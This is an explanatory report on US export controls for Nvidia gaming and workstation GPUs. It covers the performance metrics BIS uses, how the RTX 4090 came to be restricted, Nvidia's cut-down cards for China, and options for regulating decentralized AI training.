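# Should Export Controls and Reporting Rules Cover Consumer and Gaming GPUs?

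## What would it mean to extend controls and reporting to gaming GPUs?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Manufacturers first sold GPUs to draw the images in video games, and AI developers later adopted them because training an AI model uses much the same arithmetic. Developers now train the largest models on GPUs built for servers, and the United States restricts exports of the most powerful of these to China. Since October 2023 it has also restricted exports of the fastest gaming cards, beginning with the RTX 4090 from the American company Nvidia. Most gaming cards are still not covered by these controls, and no reporting rule applies to their owners.

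Two developments have raised the question of whether that should change. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites news reports that workshops in China rebuild gaming cards for AI work. Volunteers have also begun to train AI models together over the internet, on hardware that can include gaming cards.

### What a GPU does in training

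A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train one, a computer runs a batch of examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates how a small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It then repeats the process with the next batch. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying grids of numbers and adding up the products. Nvidia's gaming cards and server chips both have special circuits for this operation, called "tensor cores". In games, these cores run AI software that sharpens the picture.

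A gaming card can train a model, and it differs from a server chip only in degree. Arithmetic speed limits how fast a card can train. Memory size limits how much of a model fits on one card. A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so 24 gigabytes (GB) will hold roughly 1.5 billion parameters and 80 GB about 5 billion. Developers have to split larger models across several cards. Memory speed matters because the arithmetic circuits sit idle when data reaches them too slowly. Links between cards matter because cards that share a model must keep exchanging results.

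The table compares two gaming cards, a workstation card (a GPU for professionals' desktop machines) and two data center GPUs. The gaming figures come from Nvidia's paper on its 2025 chip generation, and the workstation figures come from its companion paper on professional cards. The data center figures come from Nvidia's datasheets for the H100 and the *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition*.

| Card | Kind | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory speed | Link to other cards |
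|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | gaming | 660.6 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | PCIe Gen 4, about 64 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | gaming | 838 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | PCIe Gen 5, 128 GB/s |
| RTX PRO 6000 | workstation | 1,007.6 | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | PCIe Gen 5, 128 GB/s |
| H100 (SXM version) | data center | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | data center | – | 96 GB | 1,597 GB/s | PCIe Gen 5, 128 GB/s |

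PCIe is the ordinary slot that connects a card to the rest of a computer, and NVLink is Nvidia's own faster connection between GPUs. The H100 is about three times as fast as the RTX 4090 at arithmetic, and its connection to other chips is about fourteen times as fast. Nvidia has since released training chips faster than the H100, so the gap between the RTX 4090 and the fastest training chips is wider than the table suggests.

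These kinds of GPU also overlap, since "data center GPU" refers to the market a card is sold in as well as to its hardware. The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 use the same chip design, though the professional card has three times the memory. The server edition of the RTX PRO 6000 uses the same type of memory as a gaming card and has no NVLink, and Nvidia aims it largely at rendering and running trained models.

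The main attraction of gaming cards is their low price. According to IAPS, high-end ones cost less than a tenth as much as data center GPUs and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. But the cards are awkwardly shaped, their driver software is unsuited to large AI jobs, and Nvidia's driver license forbids using many of them in data centers.

### How the rules measure a chip

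The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, measures chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. The definition, as it stood in February 2025, appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

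MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The industry counts each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the speed printed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

The RTX 4090's TPP is 660.6 × 8, or about 5,285. The H100's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that speed is for "sparse" matrices, in which the chip can skip many of the zeros. BIS counts only the speed on dense matrices, which is half as high, so the H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,830.

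Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. The RTX 4090 runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, at 330.3 trillion operations per second, and 330.3 × 16 is again about 5,285. But developers who train in 16-bit numbers usually have the chip keep its running sums in 32 bits for accuracy. In that mode the RTX 4090 drops to 165.2 trillion operations per second, while the H100 manages about 990. The H100 is therefore about six times as fast as the RTX 4090 in this common way of training, although its TPP is only three times as high. The workstation card does not slow down in this mode. It reaches 503.8 trillion operations per second, compared with 209.5 for the RTX 5090, which has the same chip design. That fits the observation by IAPS that Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some gaming cards, and that GPU makers have a commercial reason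 to do so, since they would rather sell businesses the expensive product.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only the parts made with modern (non-planar) transistors. The RTX 4090 has a density of 5,285 ÷ 608.5, or about 8.7. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) described density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, one that lets BIS control slower but modern server chips without also covering old ones. Density currently has no effect on whether gaming cards are controlled, because BIS controls a chip that is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" only if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The RTX 5080, one step down from the RTX 5090, has a higher density than the RTX 4090, at about 9.5, but it falls outside the control because its TPP is only about 3,600.

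A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. The size of a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP used to train the model. At its full speed of 165.2 trillion FLOP per second, one RTX 4090 would do about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore take about 1,900 of these cards a year at full speed, and real runs fall well short of full speed.

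An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. Analysts use this unit to add up mixed collections of chips, but the conversion depends on how they measure computing power. An RTX 4090 is a third of an H100-equivalent by total processing performance (TPP) and a sixth by 16-bit training speed. Neither figure accounts for memory or the links between chips.

### Training on other people's computers

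The need for fast links between computers has been the main reason to keep a training run inside one building. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored in 16-bit numbers, takes up 20 GB. NVLink can move that in a fraction of a second, while a home connection of one gigabit per second needs 160 seconds, which is far too long if the computers must synchronize after every batch. Decentralized training methods get around this by letting each computer work alone for many steps between exchanges of compressed updates.

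Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, reported that such methods often cut the need for synchronization by as much as a factor of 500. They call training "decentralised" when a community contributes the hardware and "distributed" when a single company trains across several of its own data centers. The distinction matters here because the company is still one visible organization, while a volunteer network may have thousands of contributors and, if its builders achieve their stated goal, no one in charge.

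Gaming cards matter here because they are the powerful GPUs that ordinary people already own, and because these methods shrink the disadvantage shown in the last column of the table. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is a precedent for the scale, with about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. Kryś and colleagues warn against generalizing from it to AI, whose workloads are very different, and they list consumer cards only as a potential contribution to such networks.

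### Five kinds of extension

People who argue about "extending the rules to gaming GPUs" often mean different rules. At least five are possible, and each would apply at a different point in a card's life.

BIS currently requires exporters to get a license before shipping a listed chip to a listed destination, unless a conditional license exception applies. It could extend this requirement by lowering the TPP threshold below 4,800, ending the separate treatment of gaming chips, or adding destinations. CSET noted that under the 2023 rule, an RTX 4090 going to China needed an expedited license, but one going to a Vietnam-based subsidiary of the Chinese company Baidu needed none. BIS could also change what it measures, and Kryś and colleagues suggest adding memory speed and the networking equipment inside a server. Or BIS could leave every threshold alone and grant fewer exceptions, which is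 closer to what IAPS recommended. IAPS would keep the distinction between gaming and data center chips for now, but refuse exceptions to blacklisted companies and for any future gaming card that proves highly suitable for large AI jobs.

Buyer checks, which can exist with or without a license, require the seller to find out who is buying and what for. IAPS wanted BIS to make proper checks a condition of any license exception, and urged GPU makers not to export to distributors where there was a reasonable risk of the cards ending up in a data center. A seller can check an order of five hundred cards this way, but it is hard to see what they would look for when someone buys a single card in a shop.

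With a register of owners, the government would record who holds each GPU after the sale, as it does with cars, and owners would have to file again whenever they sold a card. Nearly everyone on the register would be a gamer.

Cluster registration spares that person because the duty falls on whoever runs a group of connected chips above a set size. A similar rule would apply to any training run above a set number of FLOP. The size of cluster covered depends on the unit used. A threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents would be reached at about 3,000 RTX 4090s if the authority counted by TPP, and at about 6,000 if it counted by 16-bit training speed. Kryś and colleagues also describe "compute structuring", in which a developer divides one run among several cloud companies to avoid oversight. A volunteer network can have a similar effect even if its participants don't intend to evade anything, since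 its machines are all small and connected only by the internet. Whether such a network counts as a "cluster" depends on how the rule is drafted.

The last possibility is a feature built into the chip, such as a cap on performance in AI work or location verification, which confirms roughly where the chip is. It stays with the card through every resale, but does little about cards people already own unless a software update can add it.

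Evidence about one of these tools often has little bearing on another. Proof that smugglers carry RTX 4090s into China would be relevant to licenses and buyer checks, but it wouldn't show whether a register could find a volunteer network in Europe.

### Two aims

The five tools serve two purposes, which can diverge. The first is to deny computing power to a rival state. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives this as the reason for its controls, which aim to restrict China's access to technology that would modernize its military, including the chips that train advanced AI models. The second purpose is to monitor large training runs anywhere, whoever conducts them, so that a government can learn of a dangerous model and perhaps intervene.

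Rules on gaming GPUs can aim to keep the cards from certain countries or to inform the government about where large numbers of them are. If the aim is denial, 5,000 cards in a warehouse matter far more in Shenzhen than in Ohio. A rule that makes the cards in Shenzhen scarcer and more expensive has done some good, but an American register of clusters would not remove them. If the aim is information, both warehouses matter equally, and a government may be content for both to operate as long as it knows about them. Export licensing would not reveal the Ohio warehouse, and stricter licensing could even leave the government knowing less, by moving sales from shops that keep records to smugglers who do not.

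Decentralized training mostly threatens the second aim. Oversight has relied on big data centers being few and easy to spot, and Kryś and colleagues argue that community-run training could make runs harder to detect and shut down. They do not think it makes export controls obsolete. The new methods change where people can do the computing but don't reduce how much of it they need.

Should the United States control exports of more gaming cards than it does now? Should it, or any other government, require reports from people who own or connect such cards? The answers depend on how much AI training these cards can do in practice, whether anyone could track them, and how much the rules would burden people who only want to play games.

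## Why was the RTX 4090 restricted, and what does the law say now?

The RTX 4090 came under export control because BIS removed a condition that had kept it out. BIS's first AI chip restrictions, issued on October 7, 2022, applied only to chips that scored 4,800 or more on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The RTX 4090 was fast enough, at about 5,285, but it connects to other cards only through the PCIe slot, at about 64 GB/s, so Nvidia could ship it to China without a license. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed condition but kept the 4,800 threshold, which the card exceeded.

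### Why BIS changed the tests

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link speed test because of data center chips. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 rule by making versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links, the A800 and H800, which it could lawfully sell in China. The A800 kept the A100's full arithmetic speed, for a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, and Nvidia reduced only the link speed, from 600 to 400 GB/s. BIS concluded that chips just outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

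In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told one commenter that it was keeping the link speed test. That looks like a drafting error, because the new limits contain no such test and BIS announced the test's removal in the accompanying press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).

Even with the test removed, buyers could still get around the controls by buying a larger number of smaller chips. The obvious fix was to lower the TPP limit, and CSET thinks officials probably wanted to bring it down to 1,600. But that limit alone would have covered discontinued server chips and many gaming cards, which the government didn't want to control. BIS therefore added the density test, which leaves out old server chips, and a marketing test, which leaves out most gaming cards because they aren't "designed or marketed for use in datacenters".

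For a data center chip going to China, the limits work like this:

- The exporter needs an ordinary license if TPP is 4,800 or more, or if TPP is at least 1,600 and density is at least 5.92.
- A lighter procedure applies if TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and density is between 1.6 and 5.92, or if TPP is at least 1,600 and density is between 3.2 and 5.92.
- Below those limits, the chip is free of this control.

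For any other chip, only the TPP limit of 4,800 matters, and a chip that reaches it gets the lighter procedure.

Manufacturers can't avoid the rule by splitting the work among several small chips on one card, because exporters have to add up the performance of everything on the circuit board. The rule also covers finished computers, so a gaming PC with an RTX 4090 inside needs the same permission as the card. One commenter asked BIS to exempt computers that contain a single controlled chip, but BIS refused because exporters could then evade the rule by putting chips into computers. It applies to chips made outside the United States with American equipment too, so it covers cards whose chips come from a factory in Taiwan.

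### What counts as a data center chip

The marketing test depends on what the chip's designer did, not on how the buyer uses the chip. According to CSET, BIS and exporters' lawyers look for features that only make sense in a server, such as a socket for a high-bandwidth connection, and for public material, such as a press release or datasheet, that promotes the chip for data centers. Gaming cards therefore don't become data center chips when a company in Shenzhen fills a hall with them, although separate rules on military users, blacklisted companies and supercomputers may still forbid the sale.

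This leaves a lot for the designer to decide, as the table shows. The table applies the 2023 limits to six Nvidia products, using scores calculated from Nvidia's published speeds and chip areas.

| Product | TPP | Density | For data centers? | Shipment to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,830 | 19.4 | yes | ordinary license |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | yes | ordinary license |
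| L4 | 1,940 | 6.6 | yes | ordinary license |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | no | license, or exception after notice |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | no | license, or exception after notice |
| RTX 5080 | 3,600 | 9.5 | no | no license under this rule |

The L4, a small card for running trained models in servers, needs an ordinary license, while the RTX 5080 needs none, even though the L4 has little more than half the TPP and a lower density. A note in the rule takes the RTX 5080 off the control list because it is a gaming card with a TPP under 4,800. If Nvidia sold it for servers, its density would put it under the ordinary license requirement too.

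The RTX 4090 is about 10% too fast to qualify for that note, so it stays on the list. A version about 9% slower would not be controlled, and Nvidia soon made one for China, the RTX 4090D.

BIS wrote that the note was meant to keep the new limits from covering more and more non-data-center chips over time. A fixed limit of 4,800 can do that only temporarily, because gaming cards get faster with each generation. Between the RTX 4080 and the RTX 5080, TPP rose about 15%, from roughly 3,120 to 3,600. Two more increases of that size would bring Nvidia's second-fastest gaming card to about 4,800. If BIS doesn't change the limit, the controls will cover more gaming cards.

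### A license requirement with an exception

In 2023, the RTX 4090 needed a license for export to China, but it could also qualify for an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). These rules are consistent because only a product on the control list needs an exception. An exporter may ship an RTX 4090 without applying for a license if it meets the exception's conditions. Otherwise, it still needs a license.

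BIS created NAC for the middle band of data center chips described above and for chips like the RTX 4090 that reach 4,800 but are not meant for data centers. To use it for shipments to China, an exporter must have a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment under that order, but not before later ones. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the sale. On the twenty-fifth day, the exporter either gets a confirmation number to enter in its customs filing or learns that it may not use the exception. CSET calls this an "expedited license", which is a fair description of the process, but legally NAC is an exception to the license requirement.

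NAC does not override the rules on blacklisted companies, and no one may use it to supply a military user. But BIS requires notice only for shipments into China, not for transfers within it. A distributor in Shenzhen could therefore resell a lawfully imported RTX 4090 without telling anyone, as long as the buyer was not on a prohibited list.

Notice is also required only for shipments to Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS was much stricter about data center chips, which need a license even in friendly countries if the buyer's parent company is Chinese. For example, according to CSET, shipping an H100 to a German subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent requires a license, but shipping an RTX 4090 to a British subsidiary of ByteDance, also Chinese, does not.

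### How BIS used its discretion

BIS published no standard for deciding which notices to accept, and the little that is public about its decisions comes from Nvidia. Nvidia's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) says that NAC had so far produced no approvals for sales to Chinese customers, and that the company had received no licenses to ship its restricted products, including the RTX 4090, to China. Nvidia complained that the government was judging requests in a closed process without clear standards.

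Nvidia's account suggests that, at least at first, a procedure that looked like a formality worked as a ban, but the evidence is limited. Nvidia was writing in early 2024, about three months after NAC took effect, and it had an interest in presenting the process as unreasonable. It did not separate gaming cards from data center chips, say how many notices it had filed, or say whether BIS had rejected them or was still asking questions. Other companies build and sell many of the cards that carry Nvidia's gaming chips, and their experience could have been different. BIS can't easily settle the matter, because the law generally forbids it to publish information about individual license applications.

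If BIS did reject every notice for the RTX 4090, it acted within its powers. The rule lets it refuse the exception for any sale to China, so it can stop sales of a gaming card under the exception without a change in the law. Adding more gaming cards to the notice procedure could therefore be stricter than it sounds, depending on how BIS responds to the notices.

### The autumn of 2023

BIS released the new rule on October 17, 2023. In a securities filing the same day, Nvidia (2023) listed the products that would need a license for China and certain other countries. The list included six data center products and the RTX 4090. Nvidia expected the requirement to take effect 30 days after the rule's publication.

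On October 23, the government told Nvidia that the controls would take effect immediately for some products. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023), these were products with a TPP of 4,800 or more that were designed or marketed for data centers, including the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. The RTX 4090 was not on this second list because it was not designed or marketed for data centers. BIS published the rule in the Federal Register on October 25, with an effective date of November 17 (the press release had given November 16). For the 25 days from October 23 to November 17, Nvidia could still ship RTX 4090s to China without a license, but it needed one for the L40S, a data center card with the same chip design.

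Anyone following these events could reasonably have concluded that the RTX 4090 was restricted, then that it wasn't, then that it was. BIS added to the confusion. Its press release announced "an exemption that will permit the export of chips for consumer applications" and, further down, a notification requirement for "a small number of high-end gaming chips". The first phrase fits cards under 4,800 and the second fits the RTX 4090, but BIS named no products. In the rule itself, BIS described the part of the control list that contains the RTX 4090 as covering the most powerful data center chips, and the law firm Baker McKenzie repeated that description in its summary for clients. A reader who took it literally would have assumed that this part of the list could not include a gaming card.

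In its *2024 Annual Report*, Nvidia listed the RTX 4090 among the products subject to the October 2023 requirements and wrote that the government "has already imposed export controls restricting certain gaming GPUs".

### Did BIS mean to restrict a gaming card?

BIS set the 4,800 threshold in the 2022 rule to cover the A100, which scores 4,992, and faster chips, not the RTX 4090. It removed the link speed test because of the A800 and H800. If the RTX 4090 had been 10% slower, the same rule would have covered no Nvidia gaming cards. CSET's account also suggests that gaming cards were not the target, since officials added the density and marketing tests partly to avoid catching them.

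But BIS knew that the limit would catch some consumer chips. In the title of its explanation of NAC, it described NAC as an exception for "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities" ("IC" means integrated circuit, or chip). It classed these chips with less powerful ones that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. In the press release, it said it required notice of gaming chips to see where shipments were going and to prevent misuse that would harm national security. BIS could have exempted every chip not meant for data centers by leaving one condition out of its note, but it chose to keep that condition.

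The export rules probably covered the RTX 4090 by accident at first, and BIS then decided to keep it covered. BIS's stated aim was to monitor shipments of a few unusually fast cards. Nvidia's report that no approvals followed suggests that BIS went beyond monitoring in practice, though it doesn't show whether BIS had planned to from the start. BIS also seems to have been unsure where to set the limits, because it asked the public how to refine them to exclude more chips that are of no concern for training large AI systems.

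The 2023 rule suggests that BIS thinks a gaming card deserves attention once its arithmetic performance matches that of a data center chip BIS already restricts. BIS took this view even of a card with a fraction of the A100's link speed, which implies that it no longer believed slow links would keep a chip from being useful. The rule doesn't show that BIS considers gaming cards in general a risk.

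### Changes since 2023

Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) still lists the RTX 4090 as a controlled product. The US government has changed the chip rules several times since 2023, but the changes have focused mostly on data center chips and have had little effect on gaming cards.

In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected errors in the 2023 rule and clarified parts of it. One change split the NAC exception in two. NAC now covers only sales that require notice, such as an RTX 4090 going to China. A new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, covers sales that don't require notice, such as the same card going to Vietnam. The split made the paperwork clearer but did not change the limits for gaming cards.

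The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, would have been a much bigger change. It divided the world into three tiers and would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere, including in countries where they had never been needed. Nvidia protested that the rule would reach technology found in ordinary gaming PCs. In its *2026 Annual Report*, however, Nvidia described the worldwide requirement as one on "our data center products" and gave only server hardware as examples, which fits how BIS had treated gaming cards until then. Whether the rule covered gaming cards became moot in May 2025, when the government announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. As of early 2026, Nvidia still said the scope and timing of a replacement were uncertain.

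A less visible change in April 2025 may matter more for the fastest gaming cards. The government told Nvidia that it needed a license to ship the H20, a data center chip made for China, and any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. This brought link speed back into the controls and added memory speed. Nvidia reported the requirement without giving numerical limits. The H20's memory moves about 4,000 GB/s and the RTX 5090's moves 1,792 GB/s, so no gaming card comes close to the requirement as worded. If the government's limit is lower than the H20's speed, the RTX 5090 is the first gaming card it would cover. As Nvidia describes it, the requirement makes no allowance for chips sold to consumers, unlike the 2023 limits.

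In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to export chips to China if they had a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 GB/s. It began judging each application separately, under conditions that included testing in the United States. The main beneficiary was the H200, a successor to the H100. In February the government licensed Nvidia to ship small numbers of H200s to particular Chinese customers, after an inspection in the United States and subject to a 25% tariff. Nvidia had earned nothing from the program when it filed its annual report. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are far below both ceilings, but the change affected how BIS judges applications and didn't alter which gaming cards are on the control list. Oddly, the government was now willing to license a chip with three times the TPP of the RTX 4090 for sale in China, while the RTX 4090 remained restricted.

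The 2023 rule also did not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. CSET pointed out that year that a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent time on one from a cloud provider based in another country. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked cloud providers and others to comment on possible further regulation. A rule on rented computing power would not affect a card in someone's gaming PC. It might affect a hall of RTX 5090s in Malaysia whose owner rents computing power to a Chinese AI company, depending on whether it covered consumer cards with a TPP over 4,800. If it did, the control would depend on what the owner of a gaming card does with it after the sale, whereas the marketing test depends only on what the designer did.

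## What did Nvidia's cut-down cards for China show about performance limits?

After BIS restricted the RTX 4090, Nvidia began making gaming cards for China that score just under the limit of 4,800, three of which have gone on sale so far. The limit made the RTX 4090D only about a tenth slower than the RTX 4090 in AI work. The RTX 5090D lost far more AI speed, but probably almost no gaming speed. The RTX 5090D V2 also has less and slower memory, apparently because the US government had started limiting memory speed.

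| Card | Processing units | TPP | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 128 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 4090D (China) | 114 | 4,707 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 170 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090D (China) | 170 | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090D V2 (China) | 170 | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s |

Nvidia calls the processing units "streaming multiprocessors". They are the repeated blocks that make up most of a GPU, and on these cards each one has 128 small arithmetic cores and four tensor cores.

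### The RTX 4090D

Nvidia launched the RTX 4090D in the last days of 2023. It uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090, with 14 of the 128 processing units switched off. The top clock speed stayed the same, so the score fell in proportion to the number of units: 5,285 × 114 ÷ 128 = 4,707. Nvidia could have kept two more units and stayed under the limit, since 116 would have scored about 4,790. It also lowered the power cap from 450 to 425 watts. The card was priced at 12,999 yuan, or $1,828, according to Peddie's *Nvidia 24GB RTX 4090D Dragon for China*.

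Early testers found the RTX 4090D about 5% slower than the RTX 4090 in games and 10% slower in AI work, as Tom's Hardware reported in *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* (2024). The loss in games was probably smaller because games also depend on memory speed, which Nvidia did not change.

According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia never fully locked the card, so buyers could recover even that loss by overclocking it (running it faster than its rated speed) until it matched the RTX 4090. Peddie had guessed that a power cap might prevent this. Only a 2% increase in clock speed is needed to take the card from 4,707 to the limit of 4,800, and a 12% increase makes up for all the missing units. A company with thousands of cards might not overclock them, because overclocked cards are less stable, but it could more easily buy 12% more cards, as Peddie pointed out at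 the time.

### Raimondo's warning

Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, had warned against this kind of design a few weeks earlier. She told a defense forum in California in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit in a way that still let China do AI, she would control it the very next day. When Nvidia launched the RTX 4090D, it said the card was designed to comply fully with the export rules and that it had consulted the government extensively during development.

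Nvidia was right that a gaming card with a TPP of 4,707 needs no license under the 2023 limits, and it had no duty to leave a wider margin. The company consulted the government, which isn't the same as getting its approval, but no official publicly objected to the card.

Raimondo's test was different, though, and the RTX 4090D looks a lot like what she described. Nvidia redesigned the card to stay under a performance limit, and it does AI work at about 90% of the speed of the card it replaced. She may have been thinking mainly of data center chips. If she also meant gaming cards, the government did not follow through.

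In April 2024, after BIS published corrections to its 2023 rule, several news sites, including Tom's Hardware, mistakenly reported that a limit of 70 "weighted teraflops" now barred the RTX 4090D. That limit applies to whole computers whose processors share memory, and it counts the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need. Gaming cards have little capacity for this arithmetic, and the RTX 4090D performs only about 1.15 trillion such operations per second. Tom's Hardware corrected its story after hearing from Nvidia, and the card stayed legal.

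Raimondo seems to have had no other option with a single limit. If BIS had lowered the limit to 4,500, Nvidia could have switched off a few more units and sold a card that scored 4,450. Controlling any chip that came close to the limit would have worked better, but manufacturers, who spend years developing a chip, could then no longer have told from the published rule what they were allowed to sell.

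The 4,800 limit has no particular significance for gaming cards. BIS chose it with the A100, a data center chip, in mind, and nobody has argued that a gaming card becomes dangerous somewhere between 4,707 and 5,285.

### The RTX 5090D

Nvidia took a different approach in its next generation with the RTX 5090D, which has all 170 of the RTX 5090's processing units and the same clock speeds. It went on sale in China in early 2025 for 16,499 yuan, about $2,250. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*, the two cards' specifications differ only in advertised AI performance, which is 2,375 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090D and 3,352 trillion for the RTX 5090.

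These are sparse 4-bit operations, so the TPP is half the advertised speed times four:

RTX 5090D: 2,375 ÷ 2 = 1,187.5, and 1,187.5 × 4 = 4,750

RTX 5090: 3,352 ÷ 2 = 1,676, and 1,676 × 4 = 6,704

The cut is therefore 29%, compared with 11% for the RTX 4090D, and it leaves the card 50 points under the limit.

Gamers should hardly notice the RTX 5090D's reduced AI speed. 3DTested expected no loss in ordinary graphics, though it based this on the specifications before the card went on sale. Games do use the tensor cores, for instance to generate extra frames, but the RTX 5090D still has about 31% more AI speed than the RTX 5080, which handles the same features.

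Nvidia cut the RTX 5090D's AI speed by almost a third and left the rest of the card alone. This is probably the most useful lesson about gaming cards from the series, because regulators often hear that any limit on these cards would punish people who only want to play games. Determined owners might still get around such a cut. In 2021 Nvidia sold "Low Hash Rate" gaming cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, and by 2022 mining software could bypass the restriction.

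The RTX 5090D also showed that the performance score doesn't account for memory. The card scores only 1% higher than the RTX 4090D, so the two are practically equal under the 2023 rule, but the RTX 5090D has a third more memory, and that memory is 78% faster.

The difference matters most for running a trained model (inference). A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the card has to read the whole model from memory for each token. The RTX 4090D can read a 20 GB model about 50 times a second, and the RTX 5090D about 90 times. For a single user, that is roughly the maximum number of tokens per second, however fast the card does arithmetic. Arithmetic speed matters more when the card serves many users at once, because each reading of the model then produces a token for every user.

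### A limit on memory, and the V2

The RTX 5090D was on sale in China only briefly. In April 2025, the US government restricted the H20 and chips that matched its memory speed or link speed. Soon afterward, Nvidia told the companies that build its cards to stop selling the RTX 5090D in China, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Reportedly Prepares For a Ban On The GeForce RTX 5090D*. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China* said this left the RTX 5080 as the fastest Nvidia gaming card on sale there.

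The replacement, the RTX 5090D V2, arrived in August 2025. According to Tech4Gamers' *China Reportedly Blocks Entry of Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2 Graphics Cards*, Nvidia reduced the memory from 32 to 24 GB and narrowed the connection between chip and memory from 512 to 384 bits, which lowered memory speed from 1,792 to 1,344 GB/s. The advertised AI speed stayed at 2,375, so the TPP is still 4,750.

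If memory speed was the reason for withdrawing the RTX 5090D, the government's unpublished limit is between 1,344 and 1,792 GB/s, well below the H20's 4,000 GB/s.

The smaller memory may be a side effect of the narrower memory connection. Each memory chip on these cards holds 2 GB and uses 32 bits of the connection, so going from 512 to 384 bits means going from sixteen chips to twelve. Wccftech's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA’s RTX 5090 D v2* nevertheless treated the lost 8 GB as the main blow to AI buyers, and mentioned reports that some of them were already having cards refitted with 48 GB. Such a refit restores the capacity but doesn't widen the connection, so if the reports are right, the cut in memory speed will outlast the cut in capacity.

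### Beijing's own restrictions

Chinese customs put the V2 on a list of banned goods on May 15, 2026, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was visiting China with President Trump, according to a Financial Times report that Tom's Hardware relayed in *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The newspaper cited a document and two people familiar with the matter. Peddie, in *Second best not good enough, says China*, wrote that customs had told shipping firms and card makers it would not approve imports of the V2.

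The Chinese card maker Colorful disputes this. At a trade show in June, it told Mujtaba that China had made no such decision and that Colorful was still making and selling the card (*Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*, 2026). Colorful has an interest in reassuring its customers, but it would also be among the first to know about a ban. Perhaps customs stopped new imports and Colorful was using chips it already had. When The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* appeared in May, neither Nvidia nor the customs authority had commented publicly on the ban.

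A ban would fit Beijing's wider policy of urging companies to choose domestic chips over Nvidia's H20 and H200. As of May, China's government had not let its AI companies buy the H200, which Washington was willing to license. This policy makes the American limits harder to judge, because if few V2 cards reach Chinese AI companies, that could be because Washington made the card unattractive or because Beijing kept it out.

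### Workstation cards

Nvidia has also offered Chinese companies professional cards that meet the US rules. According to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026), the cut-down RTX 6000D attracted little interest in 2025 because buyers hoped the US government would soon allow something more powerful. That hope faded, and computing power stayed scarce.

Chinese companies responded very differently to the next card, the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia introduced in September 2026. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of them at about $11,400 each, according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Weimob, a smaller company that makes marketing software, also plans to connect about 5,000 of the cards and rent out whatever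 capacity it doesn't use, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026).

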